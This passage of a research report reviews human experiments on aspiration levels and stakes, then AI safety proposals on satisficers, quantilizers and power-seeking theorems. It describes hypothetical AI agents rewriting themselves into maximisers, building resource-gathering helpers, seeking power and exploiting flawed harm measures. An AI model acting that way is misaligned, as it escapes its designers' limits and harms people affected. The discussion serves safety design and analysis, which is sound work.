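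The small shipbuilders behaved very differently from the indebted gambler, who bets everything when he is furthest from his target. One reason may be that the gambler dies if he misses his target, whereas a firm that misses its profit goal usually stays in business. A small firm can settle for disappointing results, but it may lose that option if an expansion fails. The shipbuilders' caution could therefore be sensible, though the study compares firms that differ in many ways besides size and was not designed to determine which choices were best.

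William Ocasio proposed a different reconciliation in *Failure-Induced Change and Threat-Rigidity Under Economic Adversity*, a 1993 working paper on how firms replace their chief executives, and again in a 1995 article. He agreed that adversity narrows attention, but thought that what an organisation does next depends on which responses are most available to it. He called these responses scripts, sequences of action that people in the organisation associate with particular situations. Firms acquire them from their own past and from other organisations in their field.

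On this view, a narrow focus can still lead to a large change. For example, a firm under pressure might replace its chief executive with an outsider because it did so in an earlier crisis. The new executive may transform the company, but the decision to hire an outsider followed precedent. A firm without that precedent is more likely to promote an insider. Whether a threatened firm appears bold or rigid then depends partly on which responses are already in its baseline.

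Neither reconciliation implies that decision-makers attend to the right thing. *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz, ends with a round in which players bet part of their winnings on a final question. *The Liability of Leading* analyses bets from a tournament of the show's past champions. Leaders concentrated on the aspiration point, while the players behind them shifted their attention between aspiration and survival, which fits the idea of two reference points. But in *The Perils of Betting to Win*, an earlier paper on the same tournament, Boyle and Shapira calculated the best strategic response to the other players' positions and found that very few contestants chose it, even though these were unusually strong players.

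### Larger payoffs

In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002), Charles Holt and Susan Laury tested how people's choices change when every payoff is multiplied by the same factor. Participants made ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. At the smallest scale, the safer lottery paid $2.00 or $1.60 and the riskier one $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. An expected-value maximiser takes the safer lottery four times and then switches, whatever the scale.

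| Scale | Safer lottery | Riskier lottery | Average safe choices, real money | Average safe choices, hypothetical money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | $2.00 or $1.60 | $3.85 or $0.10 | 5.2 | not tested |
| × 20 | $40 or $32 | $77 or $2 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| × 50 | $100 or $80 | $192.50 or $5 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| × 90 | $180 or $144 | $346.50 or $9 | 7.2 | 5.3 |

With real money, people became more cautious as the payoffs grew. Someone who makes seven safe choices at the largest payoffs turns down a riskier lottery with a 70% chance of paying $346.50, giving up about $76 on average (own arithmetic). The size of the payoffs made little difference when the money was hypothetical, so people who imagine a high-stakes decision may underestimate how cautious they would actually be.

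The fact that people's savings stay the same as the bet grows probably does not explain this caution. At the highest stakes and even odds, the risky lottery pays $15.75 more on average than the safe one. A person who has $50,000 and values her total wealth by its logarithm would need only about 28 cents of that to compensate her for the extra risk (own arithmetic). She would therefore choose the risky lottery, but most of Holt and Laury's participants chose the safe one.

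Glenn Harrison and colleagues objected in 2005 that participants had faced the small payoffs before the large ones, so the order might have exaggerated the effect. Holt and Laury then ran new sessions without this problem, and participants still became more cautious as the payoffs grew. But fewer than 20 people faced each of the two largest payoff scales in the original experiment. Every participant also knew the exact probabilities and left with a gain, which is seldom true of a patient choosing a treatment or a firm deciding whether to build a factory.

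### Effort and mistakes

An agent that tries harder when more is at stake might make fewer errors, and could then aim higher without taking on more danger. People do seem to try harder. In a 2008 study, Robin Hau and colleagues let people sample outcomes from unfamiliar gambles before choosing one. People sampled more outcomes when the rewards were larger, as the search models predict.

To test whether the extra effort improves judgment, Benjamin Enke and colleagues gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong (*Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*, 2023). In one type, many people judge how likely something is from a piece of evidence and neglect how common it is to begin with. Some students earned nothing for a correct answer, some earned a normal laboratory payment and some could earn more than a month's income. The largest payments increased the time students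 spent on the problems by about 40%, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all.

Extra time helps little if a person uses it to check the wrong method. The students had to work alone and quickly, whereas someone making a real decision of this size can often consult an expert or wait. The experiment gives a reason to doubt that high stakes alone correct errors, but it does not show that better tools or advice would fail to correct them.

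Very large rewards can also make performance worse. Dan Ariely and colleagues, in *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (2009), paid 87 people in rural India to play six games that tested memory, creativity and motor skills. People who could earn the highest payment, worth several months of ordinary spending, did worse than those offered a tenth or a hundredth of it. In a second experiment, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology performed two tasks for up to $30 or up to $300. With the larger reward, they did better at pressing keys quickly but worse at finding numbers that added up to a given sum.

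High stakes did harm in one set of results and had almost no effect in the other, but the tasks also differed. Neither set showed the large improvement on mental tasks that would justify a higher aspiration level, so a designer cannot assume that an agent will judge more reliably when a decision is more important.

### Higher goals

In all these experiments, the researchers changed the rewards and let people choose their own aims. In *How Do Performance Goals Influence Exploration-Exploitation Choices?*, Raveendran, Srikanth and colleagues (2023) instead assigned people a challenging or a moderate goal and observed how they divided their time between exploring options and exploiting the one that seemed best.

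*Aspiration Levels and Exploration-Exploitation*, a working paper that appears to be an earlier version of the same research, describes the experiments. Each participant acted as a manager and chose one of three investments each round without knowing their average payoffs. These were $25, $20 and $15 in virtual money, and any single payment could be up to $10 above or below the average. The experimenters asked one group to beat an average of $25 and the other to beat $20.

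In the first study, 193 people played 50 rounds. On average, those with the high goal chose the best investment 29.1 times and the worst 7.9 times, while those with the moderate goal chose the best 26.3 times and the worst 9.9 times. The high-goal group earned about 2% more but still finished 11% short of its goal on average (own arithmetic from the paper's results).

The paper attributes this to the way a goal sorts results into successes and failures. The worst investment almost never reached $25, so people with the high goal soon gave up on it. It reached $20 fairly often, which left the others unsure. The paper illustrates this with two options. The better option meets a high bar half the time, and the worse one never does. With a moderate bar, the better option passes three-quarters of the time and the worse one passes a quarter of the time. If an agent tries each option six times, picks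 the one with more successes and breaks ties at random, it picks the worse option 0.8% of the time with the high bar and 3.4% with the moderate one (own arithmetic).

In a second study, with 200 students, the payoffs changed without warning after round 30. The worst investment became the best, and the other two became less profitable.

| Average result | High goal | Moderate goal |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in rounds 1–30 | $651.80 | $633.60 |
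| Times the new best investment was chosen in rounds 31–50 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Earnings in rounds 31–50 | $406.30 | $416.40 |
| Total earnings (own arithmetic) | $1,058.10 | $1,050.00 |

People with the high goal did better before the change but worse after it, because those who had stopped trying the worst investment were slow to notice that it had improved. The high-goal group still earned slightly more over all 50 rounds, but would have had less time to build up a lead if the change had come earlier. In a third study, 73 people played for another 50 rounds after the change. Those with the high goal again adapted slowly, but by the last 20 rounds they were choosing the new best investment more often than the other group. These results agree with earlier work, summarised in *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations* (Denrell, Zeijen and colleagues, 2025), in which the best aspiration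 level is lower in more turbulent environments.

With a higher aspiration level, Tamatsukuri and Takahashi's algorithm chose the option it had less information about, whereas these participants explored less. But in *Microfoundations of Exploitation and Exploration Behavior*, people explored more after poor results. Lauenstein, Newark and Baumann (2025) told participants how well a peer was doing, and the results support the idea that a successful peer encourages exploration. Some of the difference may come from what people have to learn. A demanding goal can help them choose among three visible options, but Raveendran and colleagues note that earlier studies found such goals harmful when people had to search for a solution.

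The three investments also varied by the same amount, so nobody could pursue the higher goal by taking a bigger gamble. Richard Larrick and colleagues allowed bigger gambles in *Goal-Induced Risk Taking in Negotiation and Decision Making* (2009) and found that people with specific, challenging goals chose riskier options. None of the three investments could do lasting damage, so returning to a poor one cost only part of a round's earnings. The working paper says its findings may not hold for a goal that none of the available options can meet. In about half of all rounds, participants with the high goal had at least one investment that could meet it.

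## Satisficing as a safety proposal for AI, 2011 to 2022

People who satisfice stop at a good-enough option partly because searching further takes time and effort. Researchers in AI safety have asked whether designers could write a stopping point into an AI system's goal to keep it from pursuing its proxy to extremes. Their usual example is a system that makes paperclips. If its goal is to make as many as possible, it always has a reason to make more, and a capable enough system might turn everything within reach into paperclips. A system whose goal is to make only nine seems to have no such reason.

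The proposal assumes that Goodhart's law sets in gradually. *“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?* (2020) describes the reasoning that the proxy and the true goal stay connected as long as the system does not optimise the proxy too hard, so a moderate rise in one brings a moderate rise in the other. A modest target would then keep the system in the range where its proxy is a good guide.

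### Three designs with one name

In these discussions, utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. Here it equals the number of paperclips. Researchers have used the word "satisficer" for three different designs:

- An expected-utility satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility is at least the bar b, so that E[U] ≥ b.
- A capped maximiser counts utility only up to the bar and chooses the action with the highest E[min(U, b)].
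- A probability maximiser chooses the action with the best chance of reaching the bar, P(U ≥ b).

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong defined a satisficer by its expected utility and gave it a target of 9. The agent is satisfied once it is 90% sure it has made ten paperclips, because 90% of ten is nine. The table compares this option with three others (own calculations). A lost gamble yields nothing.

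| Option | Expected paperclips | Expected paperclips, counting at most 9 | Chance of at least 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 for certain | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 90% chance of 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 90% |
| 8 for certain | 8 | 8 | 0% |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ | 10 | almost 0 | almost 0% |

The last option, which a reader of Armstrong's post proposed, will almost certainly produce nothing. The expected-utility satisficer still accepts it, because the small chance of an enormous payoff raises the average to ten. The capped maximiser and the probability maximiser both prefer a guaranteed nine paperclips.

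These two maximisers choose differently between eight paperclips for certain and the almost hopeless gamble. The capped maximiser takes the eight. The probability maximiser gambles, as the indebted gambler does in bold play, because eight paperclips are worth no more to it than none. The expected-utility satisficer also gambles, because eight is below its threshold and the gamble's average of ten is not.

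Capping the utility therefore removes the absurd gamble, but the agent still always seeks more certainty. *Mild optimization*, a reference article on AI systems that do not push their goals to extremes, gives the example of an agent with a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The agent ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance. It would turn all reachable matter into pink cars if doing so made the existence of at least one pink car slightly more probable. Armstrong similarly argued that a capped agent might make its paperclips and then count them obsessively.

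Raising the chance of having nine paperclips from 99.9% to 99.99% adds only 0.0081 to the capped score, but an agent with no penalty for effort has no reason to forgo even that. If its designer deducted 0.01 for the extra checking, the agent would stop at 99.9%, much as a searcher stops when another draw is not worth the effort. With a target of 9,000 paperclips and the same deduction, the gain would be 8.1 and the agent would carry on (own arithmetic). A fixed penalty for effort therefore restrains the agent less as the stakes rise.

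### From satisficer to maximiser

The expected-utility satisficer can at least stop, since one acceptable action is enough for it. Armstrong's objection was that it may not remain a satisficer if it can rewrite its own program. Suppose the agent knows a strategy that reaches its target. A maximiser with the same utility function could follow that strategy too, and would depart from it only for something with a higher expected utility. The agent can therefore expect a maximiser in its place to do at least as well:

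E[U, if a maximiser acts] ≥ E[U, if a satisficer acts]

Turning itself into a maximiser is therefore also an acceptable action for a satisficer. Armstrong argued that if the original strategy is complicated and the rewriting is simple, rewriting itself is the easier way for the satisficer to reach its target. He concluded that unless designers find an exceedingly good way to forbid this, they should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers. He made an exception for cases where other agents penalise maximisers for being maximisers.

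The definition of a satisficer does not support the appeal to ease, because an agent that accepts anything above its threshold has no preference for easy actions. The argument shows that a satisficer may become a maximiser, which is weaker than the title's claim that it wants to. However, the commenter BruceyB described a case in which a satisficer would have to become one.

Sally the satisficer appears on a game show with a target of nine expected paperclips. The show begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those she gets ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, because they meet her target. Her expected result as a satisficer is therefore

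½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

A maximiser would hold out for the ten and could expect

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Staying as she is leaves Sally short of her target before the toss, and becoming a maximiser meets it, so she rewrites herself.

Sally's difficulty comes from judging each decision separately. Other readers pointed out that an agent could choose a complete plan in advance. Sally could then plan to refuse the nine, and would not need to rewrite herself. Armstrong took this to mean that such an agent would, in many situations, already behave like a maximiser. That is true here because her target of nine is also the most that any plan can achieve. If her target were 8.75, she could meet it by refusing the nine paperclips half the time, and at 8.5 she could accept them every time (own arithmetic). The closer the target is to the best possible result, the less a satisficer can differ from a maximiser.

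The example does not work for a capped maximiser or a probability maximiser. Neither values ten paperclips more than nine, so each would score the same whichever prize it took and would have no reason to change. One reader argued on these grounds that Armstrong had misdescribed satisficers, and that the point of satisfaction belongs inside the utility function. Armstrong replied that such an agent is just a maximiser with a bounded utility function. They eventually agreed that satisficers by either definition are maximisers or quickly become maximisers.

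Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* states the problem in general terms. An agent is reflectively stable in some respect if, when it builds a successor or modifies its own code, it produces only agents that think as it does in that respect. A paperclip maximiser is stable in its goal because it tries to build only other paperclip maximisers. An expected-utility satisficer approves of building another satisficer, but it may also approve of building a maximiser.

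This matters even if an agent does not rewrite itself completely. *Mild optimization* notes that at many steps in reasoning, taking the highest-ranking solution is as easy as taking a random good one. A satisficer could also build a separate program to do its work, and a reader of Armstrong's post warned that this program might keep gathering resources after the satisficer had what it needed. The objection no longer applies if the agent runs only on fixed, simple procedures that never maximise, and never builds anything more complicated than a pocket calculator, but such an agent would be of limited use.

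Armstrong later traced the instability to the satisficer having a minimum expected utility but no maximum. In *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), he observed that if an action is acceptable to a satisficer, any action with a higher expected utility is acceptable too. He considered an agent that must instead keep its expected utility within a range, such as 4 to 6. This agent can't simply choose the highest-scoring plans, but it can still give them a small chance of being carried out. For example, it could run a plan worth 1,000 with a probability of one in 200 and otherwise do nothing, which gives an expected utility of 5 (own arithmetic). Armstrong conceded in the comments that this agent "isn't really any better" than a satisficer.

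### What the bar leaves undecided

By 2015, Armstrong thought the definition of a satisficer had a more basic fault, because it does not determine what the agent will do. He imagined an agent that can reach its target within a minute by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. The agent could press the button and stop, as a designer would expect. It could also send out a helper to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button, or become a maximiser of something unrelated to paperclips, as long as that maximiser would press the button too. All of these plans meet the target. A threshold for expected utility does not define the minimum that people expect a satisficer to stop at, so designers would have to add one deliberately.

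Simon's satisficer searches through its options and takes the first one that meets its threshold, so the order of the search determines which acceptable option it chooses. Armstrong's definition keeps the threshold but not the search, which leaves that choice open. An AI system that examined familiar actions before unfamiliar ones would probably be safer than one that chose arbitrarily among acceptable actions, but its safety would come from the search order, and the threshold would only determine when the search stopped.

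Acceptable plans can also be wasteful. *Other-izing*, an article on the online encyclopedia Arbital, considers a satisficer with a bar of 0.95 and a plan whose expected utility is 0.98. The agent could follow a worthless plan instead about 3% of the time, because the mixture would still meet the bar. With a bar of 0.5, it could do so 49% of the time (own arithmetic). People would probably find this disturbing in a system that otherwise worked as they intended.

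### Satisficers and power

A designer could have the agent pick at random among the acceptable options. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, studied this rule and several others, including maximising, minimising and choosing entirely at random. They found that all of these rules tend to favour actions that keep the agent's options open. They call such actions power-seeking, because an agent that can still reach many outcomes is well placed to pursue a wide range of goals.

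Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If the character goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose these three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, which can be assigned in six ways. A satisficer with a bar of 3 picks at random between the outcomes worth 10 and 5. In two of the six assignments, death is worth 0 and the satisficer always survives. In the other four, death is one of the two acceptable outcomes, so the satisficer survives half the time. The satisficer is therefore never more likely to die than to survive. A maximiser survives in four assignments and dies in two.

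Averaged over the six assignments, the satisficer, the maximiser and an agent that picks an outcome at random all survive two-thirds of the time. The satisficer's average is the same for any threshold that at least one outcome meets (own arithmetic). The agents tend to survive because two of the three outcomes involve survival, so making an agent less ambitious does not weaken this tendency.

Turner and Tadepalli's general theorem applies when there are finitely many options and the larger set of outcomes contains several copies of the smaller one. In the Pac-Man example, swapping death with the cherry gives one copy and swapping it with the apple gives another. These swaps must leave the whole set of options unchanged. If the larger set contains n copies, then for any utility function, at least n times as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. The theorem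 covers satisficers and quantilizers that draw from a baseline in which every option is equally likely, but not quantilizers whose baseline reflects what people usually do.

The guarantee becomes stronger when the agent has more options to gain. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner describes this as an effect of the power at stake. If survival led to 500 outcomes instead of two, at least 500 of every 501 rearrangements would make a satisficer at least as likely to survive as to die (this report's calculation from the theorem). High stakes in this sense mean more reachable outcomes, not necessarily larger payoffs.

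These are proportions of possible utility functions, and designers do not choose utility functions at random. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results do not prove that anyone will build an AI system that seeks power over the world. The results give no cause for concern if the system shares human interests, and they do not apply if changing its utility function cannot redirect it towards other outcomes, as with an agent that walks into the ghost whatever its utility function. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how far such theorems bear on the likelihood that AI will soon threaten humanity's existence. The case against relying on satisficing needs only the weaker claim that lowering an agent's threshold for a good enough outcome does not remove whatever tendency to seek power its options create.

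Lack of skill can remove this tendency. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player can reach far more screens by leaving the first room than by staying in it. But DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to learn to leave, no matter which items earn it a reward. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable algorithms to be easier to redirect, and so to show the tendency more strongly. A designer who relied on a system's incompetence would lose this protection as the system improved.

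### Raising the bar

As an invented example of how higher stakes affect a satisficer, suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 plans. Of these, 900 are ordinary. 100 of them produce one paperclip each, 100 produce two each, and so on up to nine. The other 100 are extreme, and each produces 1,000 paperclips and does serious hidden harm. The agent picks at random among the plans that meet its bar.

| Bar | Plans that meet it | Chance of an extreme plan | Average output of the acceptable ordinary plans |
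|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 5 |
| 5 | 600 | 17% | 7 |
| 9 | 200 | 50% | 9 |
| 10 | 100 | 100% | none left |

A maximiser would choose an extreme plan every time, so a satisficer with a low bar is safer in this example. But a 10% chance of serious harm is still high, and lowering the bar further cannot reduce it because every plan already qualifies. The low bar also allows plans that achieve almost nothing. At a bar of 10, only extreme plans qualify, so the satisficer is no safer than the maximiser.

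If the bar rises in proportion to the payoffs, the same plans qualify as before. If it stays at 9 while every payoff grows fivefold, the number of qualifying plans rises from 200 to 900, and the chance that the agent picks an extreme plan falls from 50% to 11% (own arithmetic). The agent is then easier to satisfy when more depends on its choice. If the bar rises faster than the payoffs, the agent becomes more demanding but also more likely to pick an extreme plan.

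The agent uses its own estimates to decide which plans meet the bar. Because these estimates are imperfect, a higher bar tends to increase the share of accepted plans that fall short of it.

The share of extreme plans in the example is arbitrary, and a real system might face a much larger or smaller one. Whatever the share, two plans with the same expected utility either both meet the bar or both fall short. Buying ten paperclips from a shop and breaking into a warehouse to take ten are equally acceptable to an agent that counts only paperclips. The calculation ignores how far a plan departs from ordinary behaviour, so an agent that has to stay close to a baseline needs a separate rule for that.

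*Mild optimization* recommends giving an agent a small, achievable goal, having it pursue that goal mildly, and penalizing side effects. The agent would have to be mild in reducing side effects too, because an agent that minimized its measured side effects could exploit any flaw in the measure. Later designs, such as those in *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, also combine an aspiration with safety criteria.

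## Quantilizers and the price of a higher bar, 2015 to 2017

Nothing in a satisficer's definition keeps it close to ordinary behaviour. In 2015, Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed a design that does stay close, which she called a quantilizer. It takes all its options from a baseline and limits how much more often than the baseline it can take any one of them. The design has a mathematical guarantee that lets a designer calculate how much more expected harm an agent risks when it raises its bar.

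### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer needs a baseline, a proxy score for each action and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It then chooses in three steps:

1. It ranks the actions in the baseline by their expected proxy score.
2. It keeps the highest-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the baseline, counting each action by how often it occurs there.
3. It picks one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to their baseline frequencies.

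With q = 1, the agent imitates the baseline. As q approaches 0, it comes closer to always taking the highest-scoring action in the baseline. It never takes an action outside the baseline, however high the score.

As an invented example, suppose an AI system trades shares and its baseline is what human traders do.

| Strategy | Share of baseline | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Hold an index fund | 50% | 2 |
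| Hold a mix of shares | 30% | 4 |
| Hold only a few shares | 15% | 6 |
| Buy shares with borrowed money | 4% | 9 |
| Corner the market in one share | 1% | 20 |

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps the top 10% of this baseline. Cornering the market and borrowing together make up five of those ten percentage points, and part of the next strategy, holding only a few shares, makes up the other five. The agent therefore corners the market 10% of the time, borrows 40% and holds a few shares 50%.

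Now suppose that cornering the market does 100 units of harm to other people, which the profit figure leaves out, and that the other strategies do no hidden harm. The baseline's hidden harm, k, is then 1% of 100, or 1. The next table compares four agents (own arithmetic).

| Agent | Average profit | Expected hidden cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates the baseline (q = 1) | 3.7 | 1 | 2.7 |
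| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 5.3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 8.6 | 10 | −1.4 |
| Maximiser | 20 | 100 | −80 |

The best setting here is q = 0.5. A smaller q brings more profit, but the harm grows faster than the profit does.

### The guarantee

A quantilizer divides the baseline frequency of each action it keeps by q. If D(a) is how often action a occurs in the baseline and Q(a) is how often the quantilizer takes it, then

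Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Let H(a) be the hidden cost of action a, which is never below zero. Multiplying both sides by H(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected hidden cost = ΣQ(a)H(a) ≤ ΣD(a)H(a)/q = k/q

A quantilizer that draws from the top tenth of the baseline therefore has at most ten times the baseline's expected hidden harm, and one that draws from the top hundredth has at most 100 times. The trading agent with q = 0.1 reaches the full ten times because all the harm comes from the highest-scoring strategy. Applying this bound requires knowing roughly how harmful the baseline is on average, but not which actions are harmful.

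The guarantee protects against strategies that people rarely use. In MIRI's example, a system built to cure cancer could lower cancer rates by spreading another fatal disease. If this plan is extremely unlikely under the baseline, a quantilizer is unlikely to adopt it even if it scores very well.

The same reasoning answers part of Armstrong's objection that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximiser, because a quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the baseline to build one. If people in its position would build a maximiser once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most once in 10,000 (own arithmetic). The protection therefore depends on the baseline rate, which would be hard to estimate.

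The calculation also assumes that no action has a hidden benefit. Suppose that half of all ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. People who choose among them without knowing this do neither good nor harm on average, but a quantilizer might favour the harmful half and do 1,000 of harm every time (own arithmetic). MIRI lists this as a weakness, noting that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, later worked out which guarantees still hold when hidden benefits are possible.

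### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score of all agents that keep expected hidden harm within 1/q times the baseline's, no matter which actions are harmful.

The proof has two parts. First, suppose an agent takes some action more than 1/q times as often as the baseline does. All the hidden harm could lie in that action, in which case the agent's expected hidden cost would be more than k/q. The guarantee therefore holds in every case only if the agent respects the cap on every action.

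An agent under this cap scores highest if it takes the best action as often as the cap allows, then the second-best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. That happens when the chosen actions make up a fraction q of the baseline. An agent that chooses this way is a quantilizer.

In the trading example, an agent that always holds only a few shares earns 6. People choose that strategy 15% of the time, so the agent chooses it 6.7 times as often as they do. A quantilizer with q = 0.15 also chooses no strategy more than 6.7 times as often as people do, but it earns 7.7 on average (own arithmetic).

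Besides non-negative hidden costs, the theorem assumes that the agent knows the baseline frequencies, estimates the proxy score correctly, and can choose only actions that the baseline contains. It also assumes that the designer wants the best guarantee against the worst possible arrangement of harm. A designer who knows more can do better. If she knew that cornering the market was the only harmful strategy, she could delete it and let the agent maximise profit among the others, which would give a profit of 9 and no hidden cost.

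Taylor's *Another view of quantilizers* (2016) reaches the same design from Goodhart's law. It treats the proxy as an estimate of an action's true value that may be too high, but not by much on average across the baseline. The agent assumes the true value is as low as this limit allows and picks the strategy with the best guaranteed result. If that result is below zero, the agent does nothing.

This last provision matters at high stakes because an agent with an aspiration level and no permission to stop has to choose something. The provision assumes that doing nothing is safe, but a patient who declines both treatments, for instance, still has cancer.

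### Searching the baseline for a good enough option

A satisficer that searches in the right way is already a quantilizer. Suppose it draws options at random from the baseline, with their usual frequencies, and takes the first one that meets its bar. Let q be the share of the baseline that meets the bar, and P(a) the probability that the search ends with an acceptable action a. Either the first draw is a, or the first draw fails and the search starts again:

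P(a) = D(a) + (1 − q)P(a)

Solving this gives P(a) = D(a)/q, which is how often a quantilizer takes the action. Benjamin Kolb's *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a proposal for testing such methods in machine learning, uses this equivalence to define the agent by a threshold instead of a fraction. The threshold version is slightly more restrictive because tied actions must be included or excluded together. In the trading example, a bar of 6 includes 20% of the baseline and a bar of 9 includes 5%, so no bar gives exactly q = 0.1.

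The bound is also easier to understand in terms of the search. A searcher examines 1/q options on average, each with an average hidden harm of k, so the total hidden harm of the options it examines is k/q on average. The option it accepts cannot have more hidden harm than all of them combined. In the worst case, the searcher rejects the harmless options and accepts the harmful one.

Armstrong's definition left open which acceptable plan a satisficer takes, and here the baseline determines the choice. The equivalence holds under two conditions. First, the agent must only consider the options it draws, without carrying them out. Second, it must judge each option by its expected score, because a bad gamble can still turn out well.

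A satisficer and a quantilizer still respond differently when their opportunities change. Suppose that gains are equally likely anywhere from 0 to 200 and a satisficer has a bar of 180, so q = 0.1. If the options with gains above 185 then disappear, 2.7% of the remaining options meet the bar. The satisficer searches longer, and the limit on its expected hidden cost rises from 10k to 37k. A quantilizer that keeps q at 0.1 would in effect lower its bar to 166.5, and its limit would stay at 10k (own arithmetic).

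A quantilizer thus adjusts its bar automatically, as Simon's agent does, because its designer fixes the degree of departure and the bar follows from that.

### The best q as the stakes rise

The cost of a higher bar is easiest to see when proxy gains in the baseline are equally likely anywhere from 0 to S. The top fraction q of such a baseline has an average gain of S(1 − q/2). Subtracting the largest possible hidden cost gives the guaranteed result:

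G(q) = S(1 − q/2) − k/q

A smaller q raises the average gain but also raises the limit on hidden cost. The two effects balance at

q = √(2k/S)

Suppose the baseline's average hidden cost is 0.5% of the highest gain, so k = 0.005S. The best q is then √0.01, or 0.1. The table shows the case where S is 200 and k is 1. All figures in this example are this report's own calculations.

| q | Average gain | Limit on hidden cost | Guaranteed result |
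|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 2 | 148 |
| 0.1 | 190 | 10 | 180 |
| 0.01 | 199 | 100 | 99 |

An agent that chooses only from the top 1% of actions can guarantee no more than an agent that imitates the baseline. Moving from the top 10% to the top 1% raises the average gain by 9 and the possible harm by 90.

If S grows a hundredfold and k grows in proportion, the best q is still 0.1. As with the expected-value maximiser, higher stakes alone give the agent no reason to be bolder or more cautious. The result changes if k does not grow in proportion to S. With k fixed at 1, the best q falls to 0.01 when S reaches 20,000. If k instead grows with the square of S, the best q rises to 1 at that point, and the agent can do no better than imitate the baseline. Its guaranteed result is then zero, the same as if it did nothing.

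The formula for q is equivalent to the reservation rule. A searcher who pays c for each draw sets her bar at S − √(2cS), so she accepts the top fraction √(2c/S) of offers. Hidden cost affects the guarantee in the same way as a charge of k for every option examined. Unlike the search charge, which the searcher can see, the hidden cost is missing from the proxy.

Take the searcher from the earlier example, who pays 1 per draw, and suppose that her options also have a hidden cost of 0.005S on average. If she ignores it, her bar stays where the reservation rule put it. If she counts both costs, the best fraction is

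q = √(2(k + c)/S)

The next table compares the two policies. The guaranteed results are what remains after search costs and the largest possible hidden cost.

| Highest gain (S) | q, ignoring hidden cost | Limit on hidden cost | Guaranteed result | q, counting both costs | Limit on hidden cost | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | 1% of S | 3.92 | 0.51 | 1% of S | 3.92 |
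| 200 | 0.10 | 5% of S | 170 | 0.14 | 3.5% of S | 172 |
| 20,000 | 0.01 | 50% of S | 9,800 | 0.10 | 5% of S | 17,990 |

At low stakes, the agent's choice of bar depends mainly on search costs and hardly at all on hidden cost. As the stakes rise, the agent at first raises its bar, for the reason the search models give. But search costs eventually become trivial compared with S, while hidden cost does not, so the bar levels off at about 90% of the highest gain. The agent then examines about ten options, while the other searcher examines 100.

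Under these assumptions, one rule can meet both demands. The agent should aim higher as the stakes rise, up to a limit that depends on how the baseline's hidden cost compares with the possible gains. An agent that ignores hidden cost does almost as well at low stakes, so good results there would not reveal the problem.

The comparison assumes the worst case, in which all the harm comes from the best-scoring 1% of options, each of which does 10,000 units of it. The harm then reaches the limits in the last row. If harm has nothing to do with the score, the agent's expected harm is 100 at any q, and the bolder searcher comes out ahead by about 815. If these were the only two possibilities, the cautious policy would be the better choice when the worst case has a probability above about 9%.

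Nobody measures k directly, so a designer will probably get it wrong. Suppose S is 200 and she assumes that k is 1 when it is really 4. She sets q at 0.1 and guarantees 150, when the right setting of 0.2 would have guaranteed 160. If she assumes that k is 4 when it is really 1, she sets q at 0.2 and guarantees 175 instead of 180. An error by a factor of four lowers the guarantee relatively little either way, but less if she errs on the cautious side by overestimating k.

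### When no setting satisfies both demands

The combined rule lets the agent trade gains against harm. The conflict returns when someone sets both a minimum gain and a maximum harm.

Suppose first that the plans the agent accepts must have an average gain of at least a fraction t of S. Since the average is S(1 − q/2), this requires

q ≤ 2(1 − t)

Suppose also that the designer will tolerate an expected hidden cost of at most h. To guarantee this, the agent needs

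q ≥ k/h

A suitable q exists only if k/h is at most 2(1 − t) and at most 1. With k = 0.005S, an average of 95% of S requires q to be at most 0.1, and a harm ceiling of 5% of S requires it to be at least 0.1, so only q = 0.1 works. If the required average rises to 97% of S, q has to be at most 0.06, so no setting works unless the designer raises the harm ceiling to 8.3% of S (own arithmetic). The conditions are stricter if every accepted plan must reach tS individually, because q can be no more than 1 − t.

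Higher stakes can create this conflict even if the agent's target does not rise relative to the gains available. In the next table, the ceiling on expected hidden cost stays at 10 while gains and hidden costs grow together (own calculations).

| Highest gain (S) | Smallest permitted q | Highest average gain | As a share of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1 | 190 | 95% |
| 400 | 0.2 | 360 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 750 | 75% |
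| 2,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 4,000 | none | none | none |

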